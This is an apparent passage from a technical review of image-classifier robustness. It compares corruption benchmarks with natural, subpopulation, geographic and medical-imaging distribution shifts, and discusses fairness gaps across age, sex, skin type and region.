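Which training method helps more also depends on the kind of texture change. Training first on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million labelled images, reduced the mean corruption error by 10.9 points, compared with 7.4 for stylised training. On ImageNet-R, it reduced the error by 1.1 points, compared with 5.4 for stylised training. Stylised training repaints images in the style of artworks, so the network trains on images similar to ImageNet-R's paintings. As with Mintun and colleagues' corruptions, the resemblance between the training and test images may matter more than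 the overall corruption score.

The evidence about geography is thin, because it comes from one training region, one other country and one type of image. Hendrycks and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure in France. Augmentation may mainly reduce a network's reliance on texture, in which case it would never help much with unfamiliar styles of building. Or current augmentations may not be varied enough, in which case one that altered the design of a shopfront might help. We can't tell from their experiments which explanation is right, because none of the methods they tried changes the design of a building.

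### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

A well-chosen set of corruptions might predict which models will do well on images from a new source, even if training on corruptions doesn't help there. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for such a set in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They began with 40 synthetic corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how much training on one protects against the other.

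Let m₀ be an ordinary network, and let m₁ and m₂ be copies trained on corruptions 1 and 2. R₁(m) is network m's accuracy under corruption 1 divided by its accuracy on clean images, and R₂(m) is the same for corruption 2. The overlap is

O = max{0, ½ · [(R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀))]}

Suppose an ordinary network keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under blur. If training on blur raises this to 90% and training on pixelation raises it to 65%, then training on pixelation gives half the benefit of training on blur. If training on blur gives 30% of the benefit of training on pixelation when the images are pixelated, the overlap between the two corruptions is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.4.

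Laugros and colleagues then used a clustering program to group corruptions with similar patterns of overlap. It produced six categories, five of which make visual sense: spatial transformations, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture. Across 21 models, the correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another averaged 0.67 when both were in the same category and 0.10 when they were not. This agrees with the evidence that training on one corruption often fails to protect against another.

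To see which sets of corruptions predict natural shifts, they drew 1,000 random sets of each design and compared the models' accuracy losses on these sets with their losses on five natural test sets. Sets that covered more categories of corruption predicted the natural losses better. For sets of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when one came from each of the six categories. Sets that drew unequally from the categories did worse. The best design had three corruptions from every category, and the table compares it with ImageNet-C. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary ResNet-50s got wrong, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

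| Natural test set | ImageNet-C | Three from each category |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.748 |

The balanced sets were clearly better for drawings, renditions and the photographs in ImageNet-A. They were worse for ImageNetV2, and Laugros and colleagues did not know why.

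Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. The main difference between the studies is how they measure robustness. Laugros and colleagues use the plain loss of accuracy, A_standard − A_shifted, which does not correct for standard accuracy. They note that this is fair only if the models are about equally accurate on ordinary images, and they consider that condition met. But their models include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-101 trained on a huge collection of web images, and similar models scored about 62% and 82% on ImageNet in the other two studies.

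According to the line Recht and colleagues fitted, an ordinary model with 62% standard accuracy loses 13.4 points on ImageNetV2 and one with 82% loses 11.2. If more accurate models also tend to lose less under corruption, the two losses will be correlated even if neither kind of robustness affects the other. The choice of measure also changes which natural test seems easier to predict. By loss of accuracy, ImageNet-C predicts ImageNetV2 best and ImageNet-R worst, but by effective robustness, it predicts ImageNet-R better than ImageNetV2 (0.35 compared with 0.24).

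All these correlations come from comparing models that were already trained. Laugros and colleagues did not test whether training on all six categories would reduce the losses on new photographs.

### Distortions that occur together

A change of camera or lighting can look much like a corruption but still differ from those in ImageNet-C, which appear one at a time. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph taken in poor light. A wider lens opening lets in more light but leaves less of the scene in focus. A longer exposure blurs anything that moves, and a higher sensor sensitivity adds noise. Many photographs have all three faults, and reducing one makes another worse. It is therefore hard to apply results from separate tests of blur and noise to a real camera.

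Their alternative is to estimate the effect of a camera setting rather than the effect of a distortion. A developer draws a diagram of what influences what, for example from lighting to exposure time and from exposure time to the image. The average causal effect of changing a factor V from v to ṽ is

ACE = E[M | do(V = ṽ)] − E[M | do(V = v)]

where M is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and "do" means setting V to that value for every image while the factors that depend on V change accordingly. If changing the exposure time has an effect of −0.10, it costs ten points of accuracy. The diagram shows which other factors need statistical correction, so developers can often estimate the effect from ordinary photographs with recorded camera settings. Drenkow and colleagues report reliable estimates in experiments on natural and computer-rendered images.

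This approach could replace part of a corruption test when the new source is a new camera. It requires a reasonable diagram and records of the important factors. It covers only factors in the imaging process, so it doesn't account for differences in what French bakeries look like.

### Satellite images

Satellite images suit a comparison of corruptions and changes of location, because people use the same models in many regions and on images affected by clouds or sensor noise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recent encoders, networks that turn an image into features for a classifier. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a simple classifier on its features, and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion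 blur to the test images.

Average accuracy on clean images from four datasets was 84%. At the middle of five severity levels, it fell to 66% under motion blur, 34% under cloud and 15% under sensor noise. The ranking of the encoders also changed. Kendall's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones) between clean images and those at the middle level was 0.39 for cloud and 0.05 for sensor noise. With only 16 encoders, these correlations are imprecise, but they fell as severity rose for all three corruptions.

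Lehmann and colleagues tested encoders on corrupted satellite and aerial images. Those trained on satellite images were no more stable than those trained on ordinary photographs. This result bears on whether familiarity with an image source helps against corruption, which is the reverse of this section's question. The evidence is indirect because the two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and training method. The researchers did not test changes of place, and they describe a new region or sensor as a more distant shift than the corruptions they studied.

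Other researchers have built separate tests for corruptions and new sources. According to *RSPDBench* (2026), REOBench applies corruptions like those in ImageNet-C to satellite models, while EarthShift and CrossEarth cover changes of geography, time and sensor. EarthShift compares performance on paired datasets, one inside and one outside the training distribution, according to *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026). Running the same models on REOBench and EarthShift would show whether the rankings agree. Any disagreement would be harder to explain because, as *RSPDBench* points out, the broader shifts usually change several factors at once. A satellite version of StreetView StoreFronts, with a new country but the same sensor and year, would isolate the effect of place.

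## Does robustness to corruptions reach every subpopulation?

Altering training images changes their texture more than the objects in them, which may be why it helped so little with French bakeries. A subpopulation missing from training poses a similar problem, since adding noise or blur to photographs of poodles doesn't show a model what a Dalmatian looks like. Even when every subpopulation is present in training, average accuracy on corrupted images may improve without improving for some subpopulations.

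### The BREEDS benchmark

Santurkar and colleagues built BREEDS by grouping similar ImageNet classes into superclasses, such as "dog" or "boat", and randomly splitting the subclasses of each superclass into equal source and target sets. A model trains on the source subclasses and must then assign images of the target subclasses to the same superclasses. All the images come from ImageNet, so differences in how the photographs were collected can't explain a loss of accuracy.

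The groups are based on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Things grouped by meaning often look different, such as umbrellas and roofs, which WordNet puts together as "coverings". Its branches also vary in size, and the one for dogs is 25 times as large as the one for cats. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that classes in a group look alike and groups at the same level are about equally broad. A few odd groupings remain, such as knee pads under "footwear".

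The researchers made four tasks, each with its number of superclasses in its name. In Living-17, a model learns "dog" from images of bloodhounds and Pekinese and is tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. In Non-living-26, it learns "dwelling" from palaces and monasteries and is tested on mobile homes and yurts. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, in percent. For the last column, the researchers retrained the network's last layer on labelled images of the target subclasses.

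| Task | Training subclasses per superclass | Source subclasses | Target subclasses | Target, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 2 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 2 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

Santurkar and colleagues tested six architectures, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, and accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. The tasks are not directly comparable because they differ in the number of classes and training images. The drop in accuracy also depends on how the subclasses are split between source and target. Models did better on the target than with a random split when the researchers put closely related subclasses on opposite sides, and worse when they kept them together.

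To check that the tasks were reasonable, they gave people a version with two superclasses at a time. Annotators saw example images of source subclasses in two unnamed groups, then sorted images of target subclasses into those groups. Their accuracy was only slightly lower than on new images of the source subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way task, DenseNet-121 was more accurate than the annotators on source subclasses but less accurate on target subclasses. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network because most annotators had presumably seen many kinds of dog before, although hiding the group names limited their use of such knowledge.

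The gain from retraining the last layer shows that the networks had already learned features that help classify the new subclasses. Retraining did not recover all of the lost accuracy, however, and networks trained from the start on the target subclasses did better. The accuracies after retraining may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the learning rate by accuracy on the test images.

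### Do remedies for corruption help with unseen subclasses?

Santurkar and colleagues then trained networks with four methods that reduce sensitivity to synthetic changes: adversarial training, stylised images, Gaussian noise, and "erase noise", which blots out a random rectangle of each image. They compared the networks by relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = acc_target / acc_source

They used a ratio because these methods often reduce accuracy on the source subclasses, and a network that starts with lower accuracy can drop by fewer points. But a ratio can make a worse model look better. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and another's from 75% to 52.5%. Their relative accuracies are 66.7% and 70%, yet the second model makes more mistakes on both sets of subclasses.

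Another, less obvious fault of the ratio is that it depends on source accuracy. Ordinary networks that were more accurate on the source subclasses also kept a larger share of that accuracy on the target subclasses. A network with low source accuracy should therefore have a low ratio even if its training method has no effect on robustness. Effective robustness would correct for this by comparing each network with ordinary ones of the same source accuracy.

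The next table gives relative accuracies (in percent) for a ResNet-18, calculated from the accuracies that Santurkar and colleagues report. The adversarial training results are for the milder of the two strengths they tried.

| Training | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Living-17 | Non-living-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial | 68.5 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 47.5 |
| Erase noise | 69.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 | 48.7 |
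| Gaussian noise | 62.2 | 48.3 | 57.6 | 45.0 |
| Stylised images | 65.3 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 42.8 |

Adversarial training and erase noise sometimes raised the ratio, but always by less than two points, including in the larger networks. Many of these gains could be due to chance, since the target accuracies had margins of error of 1 to 2.5 points. Gaussian noise and stylised images lowered the ratio on all four tasks. They also reduced the ResNet-18's plain accuracy on the target subclasses by 7 to 14 points, so the decline is not just due to the choice of measure.

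The result for Gaussian noise may be too pessimistic. Santurkar and colleagues used only one strength of noise, which cut accuracy on the source subclasses of Entity-13 from 91% to 77%. They expected a better-chosen strength to do about as well as adversarial training, though that would still be a very small gain. In the published version of the paper, they add that such methods help much less with subpopulation shift than with corruptions, and that unseen subpopulations may need different methods.

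Retraining the last layer on target images changed the results slightly. A ResNet-50 with mild adversarial training then scored one to two points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50 on all four tasks. Its accuracy on Living-17 was 87.2%, close to its 90.8% on the source subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training produces features that transfer better to related images. But the advantage mostly disappeared with stronger adversarial training, and the adversarially trained ResNet-18s did worse than the ordinary one. Retraining also requires labelled images of the new subclasses, which developers won't have if they didn't anticipate those subclasses.

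Networks trained on stylised images did worst after retraining, 11 to 13 points below the ordinary ResNet-18. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture is an important clue in these tasks. Stylised training removes much of it. This helps when fog or noise has spoiled the texture, but may hurt when a new kind of lizard has scales much like those of the lizards in training.

### Which classes lose when the average improves?

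BREEDS concerns subclasses absent from training, but augmentation can also harm classes that are present. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) shows this for random cropping, a common augmentation that cuts out part of each training image and enlarges it. The researchers varied the smallest permitted crop from 100% of the image to 8% and trained 20 ResNet-50s at each setting. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

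Their explanation is that a crop may remove whatever made the label correct. Some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the image, while others began to lose the necessary information at around 50%. Let f* be the function that gives every image its true label, and let T(x) be the cropped version of a training image x with label y. If cropping removes the object, f*(T(x)) is no longer y. Training still rewards the network for predicting y, so a network that fits all its training images perfectly must differ from f*.

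The harm can persist when developers reuse a network for another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained a new last layer on iNaturalist, an image dataset with 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one of those classes fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training had included random crops.

The effect of cropping on individual classes depends on the network. A statistical test at the 95% level found no improvement from cropping in 4.5% of ImageNet's classes for ResNet-50, 1.0% for a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny (a more recent convolutional network). Balestriero and colleagues point out that the gap between classes can widen even when no class loses accuracy, because some gain much more than others.

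Some of the losses were not real mistakes. In *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with corrected ImageNet labels, which allow more than one right answer per image. With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than four points under the strongest cropping. With the corrected labels, only 37 did, and none lost more than 11 points. Barn spiders were a poor example, because their accuracy under the corrected labels was highest with the strongest cropping.

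To explain the remaining losses, Kirichenko and colleagues looked at which classes the networks confused. About 53% of the confusions were between similar objects, such as frying pans and woks. Another 21% were between objects that often appear together, 16% between labels with nearly the same meaning ("sunglass" and "sunglasses"), and 10% between unrelated objects, such as bath towels and pillows.

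The case of objects that appear together is the closest to Waterbirds, where networks rely on the background. A crop of a graduation photograph may contain only the square cap but still be labeled "academic gown", so the network learns to predict "academic gown" from a cap alone. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite Shah and colleagues, who found that standard augmentation can make models rely more on spurious features.

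Balestriero and colleagues had tried to stop cropping images of the classes that cropping harmed, but this failed. Kirichenko and colleagues explain why with the example of cars and wheels. A close crop of a car looks like a picture of a wheel, but its label is "car", so the network starts to classify wheels as cars. The developer has to crop the car images less to prevent this, because leaving the wheel images whole doesn't help.

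They therefore looked for classes that attracted more wrong answers as cropping grew stronger. For each such class l, they set the smallest permitted crop s to

s* = argmin_s [FP_l(s) + FN_l(s)]

where FP_l is the number of images wrongly labelled l and FN_l is the number of images of l that the network misses. The table compares this policy with three others, again for a ResNet-50 and in percent. The 50 affected classes are those that lost most under strong cropping by the original labels.

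| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (down to 8% of the image) | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild (down to 60%) | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| None for the classes that suffer | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The first two rows show that the average can rise while some classes get worse. Moving from mild to strong cropping gains 2.5 points on 95% of the classes and loses 5.2 points on the other 5%, so the average rises by 0.95 · 2.5 − 0.05 · 5.2 = 2.1 points. The adjusted policy recovers almost half of the loss on those 5% and lowers the average by only 0.1 points.

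Neither study used corrupted test images, and random cropping is not a remedy for corruption, but the mechanism could still apply to augmentations that do improve robustness to corruption. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar confusions with RandAugment, which applies random image operations, and with random colour changes. Both augmentations often affected pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture, the properties that training against corruption teaches a network to rely on less. Reporting accuracy by class on ImageNet-C before and after such training would show whether the same classes become less accurate.

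### Do corruptions affect some people more than others?

A corruption can affect some subpopulations more than others. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) studied software that finds faces and draws a box around each one. Face recognition usually begins with this step, so a face missed here never reaches the later steps. They tested three commercial systems, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three academic models. They applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at five severities to 66,662 photographs from four datasets, which gave about five million test images.

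The measure compares each system's boxes on the corrupted image with its boxes on the clean one. This isolates the effect of the corruption and doesn't require labels for where the faces are. But a face that a system misses in the clean image doesn't count as an error, so the results measure stability and may understate the total error for groups whose faces the system often misses.

Age had the most consistent effect. In every comparison, corruption changed the results more for the oldest people than for middle-aged ones. Only one dataset recorded skin type, and on that dataset all six systems were less stable for people with darker skin. Five of the six were also less stable on dimly lit images. In dim light, the gap between skin types fell to zero.

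The result for gender was less expected. In 19 of the 24 combinations of system and dataset, corruption affected people who looked masculine more than people who looked feminine, and the reverse was true in four. *Gender Shades* had found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, but it used uncorrupted photographs and tested a different task, guessing gender. Dooley and colleagues suggest that longer hair may make a head take up more of the image, but they could not check this with their data. The size of the gender gap also varied between datasets, so a single dataset would have been a poor basis for a general claim.

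The commercial systems had gaps about as large as those of the academic models, which included no special measures for fairness. Dooley and colleagues tested only systems that were already trained, so they could not say whether training for robustness to corruption would narrow the gaps.

### Does robustness carry over in the other direction?

There is little direct evidence on whether training for the worst group helps with corrupted images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives no reason to expect that it does, because group DRO protects only against changes in how common each group is, while corruption changes the images within the groups.

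*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) comes closest to testing this, although it does not use corruptions. It keeps the groups of Waterbirds but changes the mix of species within the smallest one, waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods, unsurprisingly, since the training set has too few such images to show many species in many poses. A new method that also allows for changes within each group held up better than group DRO. Since a different mix of species can lower the accuracy of methods designed for the worst group, it would be unwise to assume that they can withstand noise or fog.

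Other researchers have taken methods designed for corruption and applied them to Waterbirds. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, work on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using unlabelled test images. Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics is a simple example. Many newer methods also adjust the learned constants in the normalisation layers so as to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions,

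H = −Σ_c p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Entropy is low when the network is confident, so these methods make it more confident without checking whether it is right.

Shamsi and colleagues show how unreliable this can be. They ran an existing method five times on images with severe zoom blur, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost the same each time (0.241 to 0.249), but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. To address this, they adapt several copies of the normalisation layers, push the copies apart so that they don't all settle on the same solution, and combine their predictions. On ImageNet-C, this improved on earlier methods by 3–4% when the test images had a mixture of corruptions. The gain was 1–2.5% in another setting where the mix of classes also changed during the test, which adds a subpopulation shift to the corruption.

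Shamsi and colleagues also tested the method on spurious correlations, using Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. A network that classifies a bird as a waterbird because of the water behind it may already be confident, and lowering the entropy of its predictions further could strengthen the mistake. Keeping several different copies of the network might reduce this risk if some of them rely on the bird instead.

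Even a clear gain on Waterbirds would be limited evidence that robustness transfers. Test-time adaptation adjusts the network separately to each set of test images, so success on both benchmarks would show that one procedure works for two kinds of shift, not that a network already adapted to blur or noise is better at classifying waterbirds on land.

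## Do gains on new data sources and gains for the worst subpopulation go together?

There is no particular reason to expect a method designed for the worst group to help with noise or fog. There is more reason to expect it to help with new data sources, because they often bring new subpopulations. A hospital in another country, for example, has different patients as well as different scanners. Household photographs from around the world are a new source for a model trained on ImageNet, and the model may do worse on photographs from some regions than from others. Researchers can therefore use the same images to measure both average accuracy on the new source and accuracy on its worst group.

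### Progress on household objects

In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) tested 98 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE, the two collections of photos of household objects from many countries. The models ranged from ResNets to versions of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images, and none is newer than 2023. The researchers matched the object names in both collections to ImageNet's classes so they could also test models that can predict only those classes.

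For each test set, the models' accuracy was plotted against their accuracy on ImageNet, and a line was fitted. The slope is the number of percentage points gained on the test set for each point gained on ImageNet.

| Test set | Net gain across the models (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 18.9 | 0.53 |
| ImageNetV2 | 37.7 | 1.18 |
| ObjectNet | 51.8 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 63.0 | 1.37 |
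| ImageNet-R | 73.4 | 1.50 |

The average gain on the last three test sets was 62.75 points, more than three times the gain on Dollar Street. Accuracy on GeoDE rose by 33.5 points. The slopes differ a little less, as the average for the last three test sets is 1.44, or 2.7 times the slope for Dollar Street.

Richards and colleagues name ImageNet-C among the standard benchmarks, but this comparison doesn't include it. Their results show that models improved faster on drawings, renditions and oddly placed objects than on household photographs from around the world, but not whether models also improved faster on corrupted images.

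Dollar Street labels some objects by how they are used, which may explain part of the slow progress, since a better model won't necessarily predict those labels. One transformer trained on ImageNet scored 23.5% on Dollar Street but 65.4% on GeoDE.

### How a gap can widen while every region improves

Richards and colleagues define geographic disparity as the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions,

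Δ = max |P_i − P_j|

where P_i is a model's accuracy in region i. On Dollar Street, the gap between Europe, the best region, and Africa, the worst, grew from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the best. Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. For example, suppose that each point gained on ImageNet brings 0.8 points in Europe and 0.4 in Africa. A model that is 35 points better on ImageNet will then be 28 points better in Europe and 14 points better in Africa, so the gap will be 14 points wider.

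Worst-group accuracy therefore rose even though the gap between regions widened. The newer model was more accurate in Africa, the worst region, so gains on the new source reached the worst subpopulation, but they were smaller there than elsewhere.

A gap measured in percentage points can also widen as models improve because weak models have little accuracy to lose. Suppose the odds of a correct answer are always half as high in Africa as in Europe. A model with 10% accuracy in Europe then has 5.3% in Africa, a gap of 4.7 points. The gap is 16.7 points when accuracy in Europe is 50%, and 8.2 points when it is 90%. Accuracy on Dollar Street is low enough for this to explain some of the widening.

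The choice of models to compare also matters. On Dollar Street, the ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0, only 2.5 points more. Most of the tripling therefore seems to come from the weakest models in the study.

GeoDE showed no such trend. Accuracy improved at similar rates in all its regions, and progress on the standard benchmarks did not predict any change in the gap. The gap averaged 5.0 points for the ResNets and was 6.5 points for the best CLIP model. GeoDE's photographers followed instructions about lighting and framing, which may have removed some of the differences that make Dollar Street harder in poorer regions. Only Dollar Street provides evidence that the gap is widening, but there is no sign in either dataset that general progress is closing it.

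### What narrows the regional gap?

Richards and colleagues also tested ResNet-50s trained with well-known robustness interventions, including two designed for corruptions. The natural-shift average in the table covers the same kinds of standard test as above. A smaller gap is better.

| Training | Natural-shift average (%) | Gap on GeoDE (points) | Gap on Dollar Street (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
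| Ordinary | 30.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| AugMix | 32.5 | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 32.9 | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Texture debiasing | 31.1 | 4.7 | 16.2 |
| Anti-aliasing | 30.1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| CutMix | 29.4 | 4.4 | 16.1 |

Only AugMix narrowed both gaps. Each of the other four interventions narrowed one and widened the other, which suggests that many of these differences are noise or depend on the particular dataset. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix gave the best average on the standard tests but lost AugMix's gain on GeoDE. As with French shopfronts, augmentation did little for objects that look different in another country.

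Changing the data helped more. DINOv2, a moderately sized model trained on an automatically curated collection, had the smallest gap on GeoDE of any model, 2.5 points, but its gap on Dollar Street was still large. The researchers then retrained the last layer of the transformer that had scored 23.5% on Dollar Street, using Dollar Street's training images.

| | Dollar Street accuracy (%) | Dollar Street gap (points) | GeoDE accuracy (%) | GeoDE gap (points) |
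|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 23.5 | 17.1 | 65.4 | 4.9 |
| After retraining | 76.8 | 5.5 | 77.0 | 1.6 |

Both gaps shrank by about two-thirds. On Dollar Street, higher average accuracy does not fully explain the change. Assuming accuracy in Europe and Africa was equally far from the average, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.7 times as high in Europe as in Africa before retraining and 1.4 times as high afterwards.

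After retraining, Dollar Street was no longer a new source for the model, and some of its 53-point gain in accuracy may come from learning how Dollar Street names things. GeoDE was still new, so the improvement there is better evidence that gains on a new source and gains for the worst region can go together. The preprint, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), presented the GeoDE result as more remarkable because the two datasets contain different classes. According to the conference version, however, the researchers tested only the GeoDE classes that also appear in Dollar Street. The method therefore helps with objects that a developer already has representative photographs of, and such collections cover only a few classes.

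### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

Medical datasets often record each patient's age and sex, and the same diagnoses matter at every hospital, so researchers can compare how well a model performs on the same group at different hospitals. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models tested on outside data lost up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. Their sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom a model detects, stayed above 85% in most of the tests. These figures are averages, so performance may differ widely between patients.

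*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such differences. The team, which includes the researchers behind *Change is Hard*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Each model learned to recognise one of four things: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or an image with no finding.

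They measure fairness as the gap between two groups in how often the model misses illness. For each of the three conditions, that rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the model classifies as not having it. For "no finding", it is the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy. They define the groups by age, sex, race, or sex and race together.

On new images from the Boston dataset, ordinary training (ERM) left gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Group DRO and DANN could both close such a gap with little loss of overall performance. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the classifier's features, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail. For an enlarged heart, ERM had a gap of 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80, and both methods produced models with almost no gap.

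Yang and colleagues then checked whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere. In every combination of task and attribute, models with better overall performance in Boston also performed better on the outside data. Fairness carried over much less consistently. Of 16 combinations, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in three more. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, where the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

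Half the combinations therefore had a correlation of at least 0.5, but a developer could not tell in advance which ones. The results for race are also narrower than those for age and sex, because only one of the five outside datasets, CheXpert from Stanford, records race.

To see where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into parts. They give the full formula in their preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). With E_g(S) for the error rate of group g at the original hospital and E_g(T) for its error rate at the new one, we can write it as

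E₁(T) − E₂(T) = [E₁(S) − E₂(S)] + [E₁(T) − E₁(S)] − [E₂(T) − E₂(S)]

The first bracket is the gap at the original hospital. The other two are the extra errors that the move causes in each group. Training for fairness at the original hospital reduces the first bracket, but it may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

For example, one model trained by ERM on CheXpert to recognise images with no finding had a gap of only 0.1 points between women and men on that dataset. The gap was not statistically significant and left little for any fairness method to correct. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill patients the model labelled healthy was higher by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The 3.1-point difference between those increases accounts for almost all of the new 3.2-point gap.

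### Choosing a model that stays fair

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing, each using only data from the training hospital. They first excluded any model that performed much worse overall than the best ERM model. They then applied each rule in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, and compared the chosen model's gap with that of the model picked by an "oracle", which selects the fairest model after seeing the new data.

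Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in the training data. The researchers measured this information by freezing each network's features and training a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from them. The less accurate this classifier was, the smaller the gap tended to be at new hospitals. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes this kind of information, had the smallest average gap on outside data.

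A possible reason is that a network can use signs of a patient's age or sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis. A developer can adjust the network until the resulting errors are balanced across groups at the hospital where it trained, but the link between age and disease may be different at another hospital, which upsets the balance. A network with little information about age is less affected by this change. The results in Boston fit this explanation, with a correlation of 0.82 between how much the features revealed about age and the size of the gap between age groups for "no finding".

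The advantage is statistically clear, but its size is hard to judge. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison between the two rules. This seems to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the results, because 42 combinations alone could not produce a value that small. Removing demographic information is also not always right, since sex, for example, affects breast cancer risk.

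Smaller gaps also came with drawbacks. For "no finding", models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration, so a stated risk of 20% could correspond to different actual risks in different groups. Yang and colleagues also warn that enforcing equal error rates can make a model worse for everyone. Koh and colleagues caution that some demographic gaps in medicine may arise because a disease is more common in some groups than in others, rather than because the model handles a group's images poorly.

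### Why fairness fails to carry over

Moving a model to a new hospital can change who the patients are, which diseases they have and how the images look. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) drew on earlier work about which of these changes matter for which kind of fairness, and designed statistical tests to detect which had occurred. They use A for attributes such as age and sex, Y for the true condition, X for the image, and S for the setting (0 for the original, 1 for the new one).

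A common measure, the equalised odds gap, compares how a model treats people from different groups who have the same true condition. Yang and colleagues' gap in missed illness is a version of it. For a model that sees only the image, this gap stays the same if

P(X | Y, A, S = 0) = P(X | Y, A, S = 1)

Images of 70-year-old women with eczema must look alike across the two settings, and the same must hold for every other combination of group and condition. The mix of ages and diseases can change without affecting the gap, but a new camera can affect it.

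Another measure, the demographic parity gap, compares how often the model gives a particular answer in each group. The gap stays the same if P(X | A) does not change. This condition is harder to meet in practice, because if a disease becomes more common among older patients, the overall set of images from them will usually change, even if each disease looks the same as before.

Schrouff and colleagues tested these conditions on a model that identifies skin problems from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from clinics in two American states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. An answer counted as correct if the right skin problem was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on American cases and 12.86 points on Colombian ones.

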